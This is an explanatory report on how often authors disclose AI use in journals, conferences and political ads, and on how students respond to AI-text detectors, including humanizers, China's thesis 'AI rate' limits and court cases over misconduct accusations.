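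Other weaknesses in the method exaggerate the gap. It cannot separate drafting from polishing, and many journals exempt polishing from disclosure. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) notes that the most widely accepted position is still that copyediting needs no disclosure, which leaves authors to decide what counts as copyediting. If three quarters of the AI use fell under such exemptions, the ratio would be 10 to 1. Formulaic human writing can also look like AI text and inflate the estimate.

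The search for disclosures was also narrow. It found 76 papers with statements in their methods or acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for them elsewhere. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 29 orthopaedic and general medical journals with AI policies and found that 11 recommended the methods section and 4 a separate disclosure section. Others asked for the statement in the cover letter, which readers never see, or in several places, or didn't specify a place.

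He and Bu's significance test covered the growth of AI use, not disclosure, although Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. He and Bu report that two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of journals had one, so the policies may have made little difference to disclosure either. But 76 papers are too few to settle the question, and the comparison also depends on how many of the 75,172 papers came from journals with policies.

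A check of individual articles also found a large gap between detected and disclosed AI use. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran Originality.ai on 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open, a large medical journal, published between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 articles. Only 6 of these (about 3%) included a disclosure that a language model was used for the writing.

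Some of the 195 flagged articles are probably false positives, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed. If the false positive rate averaged 1%, about 70 of the flags would be wrong, and one in 21 of the remaining flagged articles would have a disclosure. By March 2025 the detector was flagging 11.3% of articles, far more than the earlier error rate could explain.

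Fifteen articles in the sample disclosed AI help with writing, but the detector flagged only the six already mentioned. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to trigger a flag, or the detector may have missed it. Subtracting the number of disclosures from the number of flags doesn't give the disclosure gap, because the disclosed and flagged articles overlap only partly.

### When the submission form asks

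Some publishers ask about AI use on the submission form, so authors don't have to find the policy or decide where to put a statement. JAMA Network, which publishes 13 medical journals, has done this since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, counted 2,257 declarations of AI use among 82,829 manuscripts, or 2.7%. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

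In a longer count, to October 2025, authors disclosed AI use in about 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts, according to a summary reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a reply to a letter about that count, gives the highest rate as 6%.

In April 2024, BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that over the next seven months, authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts (5.7%). Of those who declared it, 87% had used AI to improve their writing.

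These rates are far above He and Bu's 0.1% but probably far below actual use. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, a preprint of the BMJ study, compares the 5.7% with surveys in which 28–76% of researchers said they had used AI in their research. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because someone who has used AI at some point may not have used it on a particular manuscript. The AACR's journals, which also publish medical research, offer a closer comparison. Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts they received in 2024.

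At JAMA Network Open, the disclosure rate depends heavily on whether researchers look at submissions or published articles. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions, the highest rate among the 13 journals, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a statement in only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. The rates differ partly because their sample starts before the submission form asked about AI. Even if all 15 statements came from the months when the form asked, the rate for those months would be only about 0.4%.

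The form also covers more kinds of AI use than Wolfrath and colleagues counted. They included only help with drafting or editing, and only when the acknowledgment named a language model on their list. Across the 13 journals, half of the declared uses were for language and editing, which would suggest a rate of roughly 2% for such uses at JAMA Network Open. The journal may also have rejected a larger share of the manuscripts that declared AI use, and some answers on the form may not have appeared in the published article. Counts based on published text, including He and Bu's, may therefore miss much of what authors tell editors.

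### Why authors answer no

Authors who answer "no" after using AI can't say the policy was hidden from them, but they may sincerely think their use doesn't count. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI helps revise or edit a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to fix the grammar of a paragraph may also revise or edit it.

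Editors also disagree about when authors must disclose AI use. Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025), in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, interviewed 18 editors, 14 of them at journals about the education of health professionals. All agreed that authors must disclose substantial AI use, but they defined "substantial" differently. Nearly half did not know how their own journal asked authors about AI use in its submission system.

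Other authors may be afraid to answer truthfully. The editors insisted that their journals do not punish disclosure. But one recalled colleagues saying "they used AI, we need to discuss this", even though the form promised that the answer would not affect the decision. Experiments suggest that admitting AI use can make people trust a writer less, so the fear is reasonable.

The AACR's records give authors another reason to worry, because its journals rejected manuscripts without peer review substantially more often when a detector flagged AI text in them, wherever the authors worked. This doesn't show that editors were punishing AI use, since weaker papers may contain more AI text. The comparison is also based on detector results, not on what authors declared.

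### Elsevier's standard declaration

Journals can also make disclosure easier by supplying the wording. Elsevier asks authors to include a separate declaration on generative AI in the manuscript. Its standard text begins "during the preparation of this work the authors used", followed by the tool and the purpose.

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, studied 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals. To measure how many disclosed AI help with writing, Cokyasar searched the full text of a sample of 12,866 articles, including subscription articles, and weighted the results to match the whole collection. No article from before 2023 disclosed such help. The share of articles that did reached 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

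| Publisher | Articles in 2025 with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Elsevier | 7.0% |
| MDPI | 2.2% |
| IEEE | 1.4% |
| Wiley | 1.4% |
| American Chemical Society | 0% |
| Royal Society of Chemistry | 0% |

Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with an AI-use disclosure. Without Elsevier, the share of articles with a disclosure in 2025 would have been 1.3%. Cokyasar concludes that the overall share mostly reflects where publishers ask authors to declare AI use.

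The search may exaggerate Elsevier's lead because it covered only three phrasings, including the standard declaration, and missed statements worded differently. Elsevier's authors may also use AI more than other publishers' authors, since the study does not compare AI use by publisher. Still, the fivefold difference from IEEE and Wiley is large, and the ready-made text plausibly explains much of it.

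Even at Elsevier, 93% of articles had no disclosure. In the full sample, words that language models overuse were about twice as common in articles published after ChatGPT's release as in earlier ones. A standard declaration may lead more authors to disclose AI use, but most authors who use AI probably still don't.

Cokyasar suggests that He and Bu's rate was so much lower because their sample contained mostly open-access papers and left out many of Elsevier's. That can't be the whole reason, because even without Elsevier, the engineering rate for 2025 was three times He and Bu's 0.43% for the first quarter of that year. Later articles had more disclosures, and Cokyasar's search covered the whole article except the reference list.

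### Conferences where disclosure is common

Rates were much higher at two computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) used a language model to search for statements about AI use in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. It found them in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

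Many of these statements reveal little. At ICLR, 96.5% of statements mentioned editing the paper, while 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who rated synthetic data as the use that most needed disclosure and editing as one that rarely did. Authors may disclose editing so often because it is the most common use, or because it is the least embarrassing to admit.

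The same three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors say a language model helped only with the language and took no part in the research. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that shared authors did not explain the duplicates, and Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. Perhaps many authors copied it from the same source or had a chatbot write it. Some of them may have described their AI use correctly, but a reader can't tell which.

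Journal authors also use safe wording. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) found statements in 51 of 2,046 research articles (2.5%) from the first half of 2025. The statements averaged 43 words and often said only that AI had improved the text. A few declared that the authors had not used AI, so slightly fewer than 2.5% of the articles disclosed AI use.

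ICLR made a section on AI use compulsory for its 2027 conference and listed tasks that authors should consider. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* examined 160 of the resulting statements, and none reported using no AI. Of the 159 that described AI help with producing the paper, 61 mentioned only help with the text and similar tasks, 37 added help with code, and 37 added help with the research itself. The other 24 described AI doing some of the research largely on its own.

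About 62% of the statements therefore went beyond writing help, whereas a year earlier only 16% had mentioned code. The new format may have prompted fuller answers, but AI tools also improved over the year and researchers probably used them for more tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the rule alone.

Some authors still have a reason to be vague about their use of AI. In the same study, researchers simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer decided which papers to accept. With the reviewers that significantly penalised AI agents, accepted papers were 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to lose their place if they disclosed an agent's work than if they were reviewed again unchanged. Real conferences do not decide this way, but an author who expects AI to play a part in reviewing may prefer a phrase like "assisted with experiments".

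### Why the rates differ so much

| Papers | Where authors declare AI use | Share declaring it |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu, early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.43% |
| Medical education, 2025 | Anywhere in the article | 2.5% |
| JAMA Network, 2023–2025 | Submission form | 3.3% |
| Engineering, 2025 | Anywhere in the article | 3.7% |
| BMJ Group, 2024 | Submission form | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 | Checklist or main text | 40% |
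| ICLR 2026 | Usually a separate section | 64% |
| ICLR 2027 | Compulsory section | All 160 sampled |

Timing explains some of the differences. Disclosure was rising quickly everywhere, and BMJ Group's data end in November 2024, while authors submitted their ICLR 2026 papers in September 2025. But the medical education and engineering articles are also from 2025, so timing can't explain a difference of more than tenfold.

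Computer scientists probably also use AI more and find it easier to admit. They build these tools, and many of their conferences introduced policies early. Of 65 leading conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, 35 had disclosure guidelines. An author who declares AI use doesn't stand out at a conference where most papers have a statement, but does in medicine, where few authors declare it.

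ICLR and EMNLP cover similar fields, so the difference between their disclosure rates may have more to do with format. ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, while EMNLP let authors use a checklist instead. But only the ICLR data include rejected papers, and authors wrote their ICLR papers a few months later. Format also can't explain the low rates at JAMA Network and BMJ Group, where every author had to answer a direct question.

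There is little evidence that sanctions affected whether authors declared AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that conferences did not strictly enforce their disclosure rules, although some authors may have expected them to. NeurIPS later made non-disclosure riskier by rejecting some position papers partly because their authors had denied AI use or not declared it. Nobody has yet measured whether this led more authors to declare AI use.

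A compulsory section with a list of tasks looks more likely to get more authors to declare AI use than a general instruction or a yes-or-no question. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend stating which tasks authors must disclose, which they should disclose and which are optional. Agreeing on the list would probably be hard, because views varied widely among respondents to their survey.

### Political advertising in the 2026 midterms

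Low disclosure also occurs outside science. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a strong increase in AI use in British and Swedish parliamentary documents, whose authors consistently failed to disclose it despite strong recommendations to do so. In the United States, political advertisers are sometimes legally required to disclose AI use.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, began counting AI-made ads during the 2026 midterm campaign. In May, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at at least $19.7 million. By early September, the group had identified at least 164 ads, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reported that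 the total had reached 220 videos by 11 October, more than 70% of which did not disclose the use of AI.

The true share without a disclosure could be higher, because the project found some ads by searching for AI disclaimers and will have missed undisclosed ads that nobody recognised as AI-made. It could also be lower, because the project followed news reports too, and journalists may pay more attention to ads meant to deceive.

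A political ad can legally use AI without disclosing it in some cases. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that there was essentially no federal regulation of AI in political ads and that 28 states had passed laws, most of which required disclosure. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from an American law firm, put the number of states at more than 30 in June. The most common type of law requires a label on deepfakes, which the Wesleyan project defines as videos that show people doing or saying things they did not. Even in a state with such a law, a campaign may not have to disclose that it used AI to generate a background or replace stock footage.

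There seems to be no published count of how many of the 220 videos legally required a label. Producing one would require checking each video against the law of the state where it ran, including its definition of a deepfake. Without that count, the 70% can't be read as a rate of lawbreaking or compared directly with disclosure rates at journals that require every author to answer.

Two videos from the Texas primaries show that labels can depend on the platform as well as the advertiser. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Senator John Cornyn had posted, without disclosure, a fake AI video of a rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". A parody of President Trump as a baby had YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label. The newspaper had to add its own AI label when it printed a screenshot.

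Oregon offers a clearer legal test because state law requires campaigns to disclose AI use in political ads. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported in July that officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, had broken this law with a series of social media videos. Lockwood had already lost the primary in May, so any penalty would come too late to inform primary voters.

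## Surveys, sales and word counts: how students and writers adapt

A published paper shows whether its authors declared AI use, but not what they edited, bought or checked before submitting it. Most evidence about those steps comes from student surveys, press interviews, and companies that sell detectors or humanizers. This evidence often shows what people do but not why, because someone hiding AI use and an honest writer afraid of a false flag may do the same things.

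| Response | Someone hiding AI use | An honest writer |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Removes signs of AI from its output | Changes their own words in case they look like AI |
| Using a humanizer | Disguises AI text | Lowers a high score on their own text |
| Checking the text in a detector first | Sees whether the disguise worked | Finds a false flag before the instructor does |
| Keeping a process record | Fakes one | Saves real drafts |

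### Using AI less

Students say a ban would make them much less likely to use AI. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) analysed survey answers collected from 634 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. If they could use AI freely, 52.5% said they were likely or extremely likely to do so. The share was 42.2% with no explicit policy, 40.9% if they had to cite AI, and 13.3% under a ban.

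Each student rated all four policies in the same question, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. A Norwegian study that Contractor and Reyes cite avoided this problem by showing each student only one policy, and a ban still lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women. But students may not do what they say they intend to do. ICML's ban lowered AI involvement in reviews by only about a fifth, and more than half of the master's applicants in the admissions study submitted AI-written essays despite a ban.

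About 79% of Middlebury students surveyed said they understood when and where they could use AI in class, though the survey did not test whether they were right. Another 19% found the rules unclear. Only 31.4% knew how to cite AI properly, which may be one reason why some were put off by a rule that would have let them use AI as much as they liked, as long as they cited it.

Middlebury has no college-wide policy, so students have to learn each instructor's rules. That may not be a disadvantage if the rules are clear. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (Dagtekin and Erkalkan, 2026), a review of 16 publications, cites one study in which classroom policies influenced students more than university-wide ones. It also concludes that vague guidance makes hidden use more likely. Dagtekin and Erkalkan chose the publications for their relevance, so the review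 may not represent the wider research.

### Fear of an accusation

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, which the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) commissioned in December 2025. Being accused of cheating was the most common reason students gave for being less likely to use AI, though the share choosing it fell from 53% a year earlier to 42%. The share put off by a university's ban or discouragement also fell, from 31% to 21%.

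Few students avoid AI altogether because of this fear. The share who had used it in some way for assessed work rose from 89% to 94% over the same year. The fear may affect what they use AI for, since the share who used it to generate text for any purpose fell from 64% to 56%. Stephenson and Armstrong say the reason for this fall is unclear and suggest that students may have moved to more specialised tools.

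The 42% includes students who break the rules and fear that someone will notice. YouGov asked more directly about false accusations in a poll commissioned by Studiosity, a company that sells student support. Three quarters of UK students who used AI felt stressed that a detector would wrongly flag their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). People can also feel stressed without changing their behaviour, so the two figures don't conflict.

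Students who don't use AI to write can also fear being flagged. One student in the HEPI survey had never used AI to write an assignment but described a "constant worry" about detection. Another avoided certain words in essays in case they triggered a flag. These are individual comments, and the survey did not count how many students change their writing for this reason.

### Editing AI text

A quarter of the students in the HEPI survey said they had at some point generated text with AI and edited it before putting it into assessed work, the same share as a year earlier. In answer to another question, 17% said they had generated text and then edited it with a digital tool. That group probably includes students who use humanizers, but also those who use a grammar checker. If students answered honestly, 17% is a rough upper limit on humanizer use for coursework.

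The share of students who reported putting AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. We might expect that share to fall if detectors were pushing many students to disguise AI text. But more universities now allow AI in some assignments, and students may have become more willing to admit using it. Students who edit AI output may also be trying to improve it rather than avoid a flag.

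### The market for humanizers

Sales and traffic figures show demand for humanizers, but not how many students use them. *DAMAGE* (2025) found that in January 2025, two of the four most popular custom chatbots for writing in OpenAI's store were humanizers. Undetectable AI, one of the best-known sellers, claimed more than 22 million users as of March 2026, according to Karr and colleagues.

Undetectable AI has an interest in reporting a high number, and its 22 million "users" could include everyone who ever tried the site. Some may have come only to check a text, since the company also advertises a detector. It promises to refund the cost of humanizing a text if a detector flags the result, but a student who faced a hearing after such a flag would get back only the fee.

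The Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes how companies promote humanizers to students in TikTok and YouTube videos, some of which carry no advertising label. It also reports that honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. Wang and colleagues found that humanizers may alter numbers or quotations, so an honest student who uses one could start with an accurate essay and submit one with errors.

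Some companies serve both students and the staff who check their work. Grammarly has a tool that helps professors look for AI misconduct in a document's version history. Its app can also generate text, humanize it and replace phrases that a detector might flag. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's parent company, told the newspaper that the race between detection and evasion was "ultimately, a dead end". She estimated that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use, but the article gives no data for this.

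Turnitin has responded by adding a tool to detect AI-paraphrased text in July 2024 and one for humanized text in August 2025, according to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025). Turnitin's press release (2025) described the second tool as a way to find text that humanizers may have "intentionally modified". That description also fits an essay that a student wrote themselves and ran through a humanizer to avoid a false flag. An instructor could easily mistake that for an attempt to hide AI use.

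There is much less evidence that students switch to another chatbot to avoid detection. People who use a humanizer may not need to switch, even if their chatbot watermarks its text. *DAMAGE* reports a test in which paraphrasing made Google's SynthID watermark much harder to detect.

AI has not replaced ordinary copying. Between late 2019 and late 2022, 6.86% of the papers that customers submitted to Turnitin matched existing sources for more than 80% of their text. Since April 2023 the figure has been 6.16%, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use*.

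### Checking a text before submitting it

Students usually can't see their Turnitin scores, so some buy them. The Young Reporter, a student newspaper in Hong Kong, found sellers on the shopping site Taobao offering Turnitin reports for about 30 yuan ($4). One student, whom the newspaper calls Chris, uses the reports to make sure his score is below 20% before he submits an assignment. He thinks this is unfair to students who don't know about the service.

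Chris also leaves grammatical mistakes in his work on purpose, because he would rather lose marks for grammar than for the whole assignment. Another student, Lai, studies books on academic writing for examples of phrasing that looks human, which may also improve Lai's writing.

In *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, Moorhouse and Jia (2026) argue that sellers of AI-detection checks profit from anxious students. Universities could undercut the sellers by showing students their scores for free.

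### Process records and fake typing

A record of the writing process lets honest students leave their prose as it is. Turnitin says nearly 100 American secondary schools and districts tried Clarity, its controlled writing environment, in the product's first 60 days. That is a small number for a company with more than 16,000 customers, but two months is a short time for schools to adopt new software.

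In April 2026 Turnitin reported that more than 60% of recent customer feedback prioritised transparency about how students use AI. Customers who give feedback may not be typical, and Turnitin sells a product that meets this demand.

Other companies sell autotypers, which enter AI text into a document slowly, with fake typos and revisions, so that its version history looks like a person's work. They exist because teachers such as John Grady in Ohio now check those histories. As autotypers spread, an ordinary version history becomes weaker evidence for honest students. Notes, early outlines and a student's ability to explain the choices in the text are harder to fake convincingly.

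There seems to be no survey of how many students keep records to protect themselves. Some universities require students to keep them. Since November 2024, Fudan University in Shanghai has told undergraduates to keep material from before an AI tool processed it, in case someone questions their thesis.

### China's limits on the "AI rate"

Many Chinese universities run every thesis through a detector and set a maximum "AI rate", the share of the text the detector attributes to AI. The limits vary widely, according to Huanqiu's *Graduation Theses to Be Checked for AI Content*, a report by the state broadcaster CCTV from May 2026, and Huxiu's *This Year's Graduates Are Busy Separating Their Theses from AI* (2026).

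| University | Highest AI rate allowed in an undergraduate thesis |
|---|---|
| Sichuan University, science, engineering and medicine | 15% |
| Sichuan University, humanities | 20% |
| Zhengzhou University | 40% |
| Guangxi Normal University | 40% |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 40% |

The same thesis could therefore pass at one university and fail at another. At Beijing Normal University (2026), a student whose thesis fails has at least a week to revise it and gets one more check. After a second failure, the student must write the thesis again and defend it with a later group. A teacher at a university in Jiangsu province said that students there cannot defend a thesis with a rate above 40%, and that those between 20% and 40% have to revise first (Zhou and Ma, 2026, *When AI Detection Conflicts with Researchers' Real Work*).

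China's law on academic degrees treats ghostwriting as misconduct for which people can lose their degrees. In *Technical Scrutiny and Jurisprudential Reflections on AIGC Detection*, Wang Jiarui (2026) writes that universities generally count AI ghostwriting as misconduct and use outside detection companies' scores as their main benchmark.

Under the rules at Chicago or Melbourne, an honest student with a high score can explain how they wrote the essay. But if a fixed limit alone decides whether a thesis goes forward, explaining doesn't help, and the student has to lower the score.

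### What Chinese students do to lower the score

Some students use AI less, as the universities intended. An English major at Zhengzhou University told Huxiu that she used AI only to develop ideas and find sources, then read the sources and wrote the thesis in her own words. She still spent almost 100 yuan on detector checks.

Others rewrite text that they say is their own. Hu and Zhang (2026) interviewed dozens of students from the class of 2026 for *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*. Some had removed technical terms, rearranged paragraphs and changed their style, which sometimes lowered the score but made the thesis less coherent. One postgraduate spent 780 yuan ($110) on revisions and checks after software flagged descriptions of experiments the student had carried out.

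The limits can also affect supervision. A law graduate told Hu and Zhang that supervisors rarely suggest substantive changes to a final draft because even a small revision could push it over the limit. If so, the detector discourages the human feedback that a thesis is supposed to involve.

Many students pay for help lowering their AI rates. In June 2025 China Daily found an online shop that charged 32 yuan to lower the AI rate of a 5,000-word thesis and made more than 50 such sales a day. An expert it quoted called the service a "pseudo-demand generated by administrative indicators". Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Students, the New Tactic Against AI Checks* describes a student who had written most of her dissertation herself. Eight hours of editing lowered its rate only from 17% to 14%, so she paid a company 360 yuan to reduce it further.

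Chatbots can also lower a score, though not reliably. A final-year student told CCTV that her thesis had scored 56%, with 97% for a project plan that she and her team had written. She had used AI to find and add some theoretical material. She lowered the score to 0% by having a chatbot rewrite the text in a more conversational style. In another CCTV report, *Is “Using AI to Check the AI Rate” Reliable?* (2026), a chatbot's rewrite raised a thesis's score from 62% to 94%. The programme presented this as a typical example and did not name a student.

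Nearly all of these accounts come from students who spoke to journalists, and a student who had used AI heavily would have reason to deny it. Students who are falsely flagged are also more likely to complain than those who pass. The accounts can't show how often detectors flag honest students, but they do show that some students now routinely pay to lower their scores. Most of the students Hu and Zhang interviewed did not oppose detection outright, because they thought some classmates relied too much on AI.

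### The October 2026 upgrade

Complaints grew after CNKI, China's largest academic database and a major seller of AI detection, upgraded its algorithm on 24 October 2026. Users reported that unchanged texts got much higher scores and that the software had flagged project titles, authors' names and literary classics as AI-generated. Guangming's *CNKI's AI Rates “Soar”?* (2026) reports that CNKI's customer service said the upgrade had raised scores and called this a transitional phase.

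The Paper's *CNKI's AI Detection Unchanged a Week After Doubts Emerged* (2026) tested one article whose author said it involved no AI. CNKI gave it an AI score of 30.1%, and the rival platforms VIP and Wanfang gave it 35.94% and 25.22%. Under a 30% limit, the article would have passed only on Wanfang. All three scores had barely changed in five days, so large jumps in the score of an unchanged text may come more from detector upgrades than from random variation. None of the three companies had given a substantive answer to the news site's questions by 24 November.

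The detectors also miss AI text. Hu and Zhang submitted an article written entirely by DeepSeek to several commercial platforms, and one gave it an AI rate of 0%. A master's student in Guangdong told Zhou and Ma that a research proposal the student wrote scored 22.4%, while a freshly AI-generated text scored 0%.

CNKI charges individuals 2 yuan per 1,000 characters, so each check of a 30,000-character thesis costs 60 yuan. Cheng (2026), in *Thesis “Quality Checks” Should Not Rely Too Much on AI Detection*, points out that the platforms set the standard, sell the checks and earn more when scores fluctuate. This is a conflict of interest, but Guangming notes there is no evidence that CNKI raised scores to increase its income.

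### Official and university responses in China

China still had no national standard for AI detection in November 2026, Zhou and Ma reported. *Theses Have an “AI Line of Defence”* (Bi, 2026) reports that a May 2026 guideline for graduate theses instead requires students to state which AI tools they used, for what purpose and at which stage, and adds questions about AI use to the thesis defence. Many of the complaints that spring came from undergraduates, whom the guideline does not cover.

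Some universities have made the score less decisive. Nanjing University treats it only as a reference and does not use it to judge originality. Shanxi Agricultural University requires a supervisor or a panel to review a thesis before it can fail. At Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, experts assess theses that exceed the 40% limit, and an official there told CCTV that the check is not the sole basis for a decision.

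Cheng, writing in the official China Education Daily, wants all universities to add human review and an appeals process that considers drafts and editing history. These steps would help an honest student only if the reviewers were willing to overrule a detector's score.

### The decline of "delve"

Word counts can show changes that people don't report in surveys. In early 2024, researchers publicised several words that ChatGPT overused, most famously "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and found that "delve" and several others began to appear less often soon afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to become more common.

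If authors had stopped using AI, both kinds of word should have become rarer. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors instead chose among the AI's outputs or edited them. That would explain the difference, because "delve" is easy to notice and replace, while "significant" is so common in scientific writing that few readers would suspect it.

A change in the models could produce the same pattern. AI companies also heard the jokes about "delve", and they released new models in 2024. They had more reason to train away a notorious word than an ordinary one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same drafts to successive models and counting how often words like "delve" appear in the output. If the models still used "delve" as often as before while it became rarer in published abstracts, authors must have been removing it.

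Both writers and models have probably changed, but Naser's word counts from grant abstracts can't show how much each contributed either. Scientists everywhere use much the same chatbots, so new models should eventually have made words typical of AI rarer at every funder, but at NIH those words were still becoming more common in 2026. However, the time between writing an application and receiving a grant varies, so the NIH figures may partly reflect older models.

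It is also hard to tell whether people avoid these words in their own prose. As long as "delve" is more common than it was before ChatGPT, its decline could be due entirely to AI text using it less. If it became rarer than before ChatGPT, either people would have stopped using it themselves or AI would have edited it out of their drafts. The British student is one person who does avoid certain words. An instructor who still treats "delve" as a sign of AI may therefore miss people who have learned to remove it and suspect those who have always used it.

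## Case files: what hearings, appeals and courts reveal

An instructor who suspects a student because of a word like "delve" may drop the matter after one conversation. If the case goes further, someone has to write down the accusation, the evidence and the reasons for the decision, and a student who loses can sometimes take that record to court. These records show how much a detector score influenced the decision, what else persuaded the decision-makers, and how the accusation affected the student.

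Case files come mostly from people who contested an accusation, so they can't show how often detectors are wrong. They also leave out people who use AI carefully enough to avoid suspicion. The number of cases is small too. Schlotfeldt and Brelle (2026) list rulings from only six dates between November 2023 and February 2026 in their update on German case law about AI in exams.

### What has to be proved, and to whom

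Universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which American rules call a preponderance of the evidence. Adelphi University in New York and the University of Minnesota both asked whether a violation was more likely than not.

American courts then ask a narrower question than whether the student used AI. A New York court checks whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. In Minnesota, the court looked for substantial evidence behind the decision. A student who claims that a public school violated the US Constitution must show that it gave too little notice or opportunity to respond, or that its conduct "shocks the conscience". A student can therefore win without being cleared of using AI, or lose despite being innocent.

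German administrative courts examine the evidence of cheating more directly. The university has the burden of proof, but it can rely on *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie evidence. The facts must fit a typical pattern that general experience links to cheating, and nothing in the particular case can make another explanation seriously possible. A student who offers another explanation must show that it is realistic, which may be hard for someone who kept no drafts.

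### Adelphi University and the 100% score

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi, submitted a history essay in November 2024. He has autism and had help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin's detector scored the essay 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newsday reported that the essay was deemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

According to *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), the professor also reported that Newby denied using AI to produce the essay but said he had used Grammarly. He could have used it for anything from checking spelling to generating text. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, one of them Grammarly's own, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

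Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was light, but CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a second offence could have meant expulsion. The next day the professor wrote to Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but that the office seemed to hold students responsible unless they objected a second time. He advised Newby to reply that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later.

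In January 2026, 14 months after the accusation, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the decision and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email at least weakened the accusation, on which everything else depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

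The email is ambiguous. The professor was clearly surprised by the procedure, but he did not say outright that he had changed his mind about the essay. Even without the email, the procedural failings might have been enough to annul the decision, because a New York court can do so if a university has not substantially followed its own rules.

CBS News reported that the court found Newby did not use AI to cheat, but the judgment contains no such finding. Marber also did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. She faulted Adelphi for failing to consider the two 0% results, without deciding that they were right. The case is a good precedent for students whose university skips its own procedure, but it would help a student with the same score much less if the university had followed every step.

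### A flag that led to other evidence in Hingham

*Harris v. Adams* also began with a detector result. In December 2023, two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts submitted a script for a history documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and Turnitin flagged parts of it. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) describes how the teacher then investigated further.

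She opened the document's revision history, which showed large blocks of pasted text. One of the students, whom the court calls RNH, had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. She ran two more tools, which also indicated AI use. The script's first and third footnotes cited books that do not exist, the third supposedly by "Jane Doe". In a meeting with the head of department, RNH admitted copying text from Grammarly, and later that day he described the prompt he had used.

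RNH got a Saturday detention and zeros on two of the project's six parts, but could redo the project alone on a new topic. His grade for the year was a C-plus. His teacher calculated that it would have been a B-minus if she had marked the original work on quality alone. His parents sued, asking for a B and a clean disciplinary record before he applied to selective universities.

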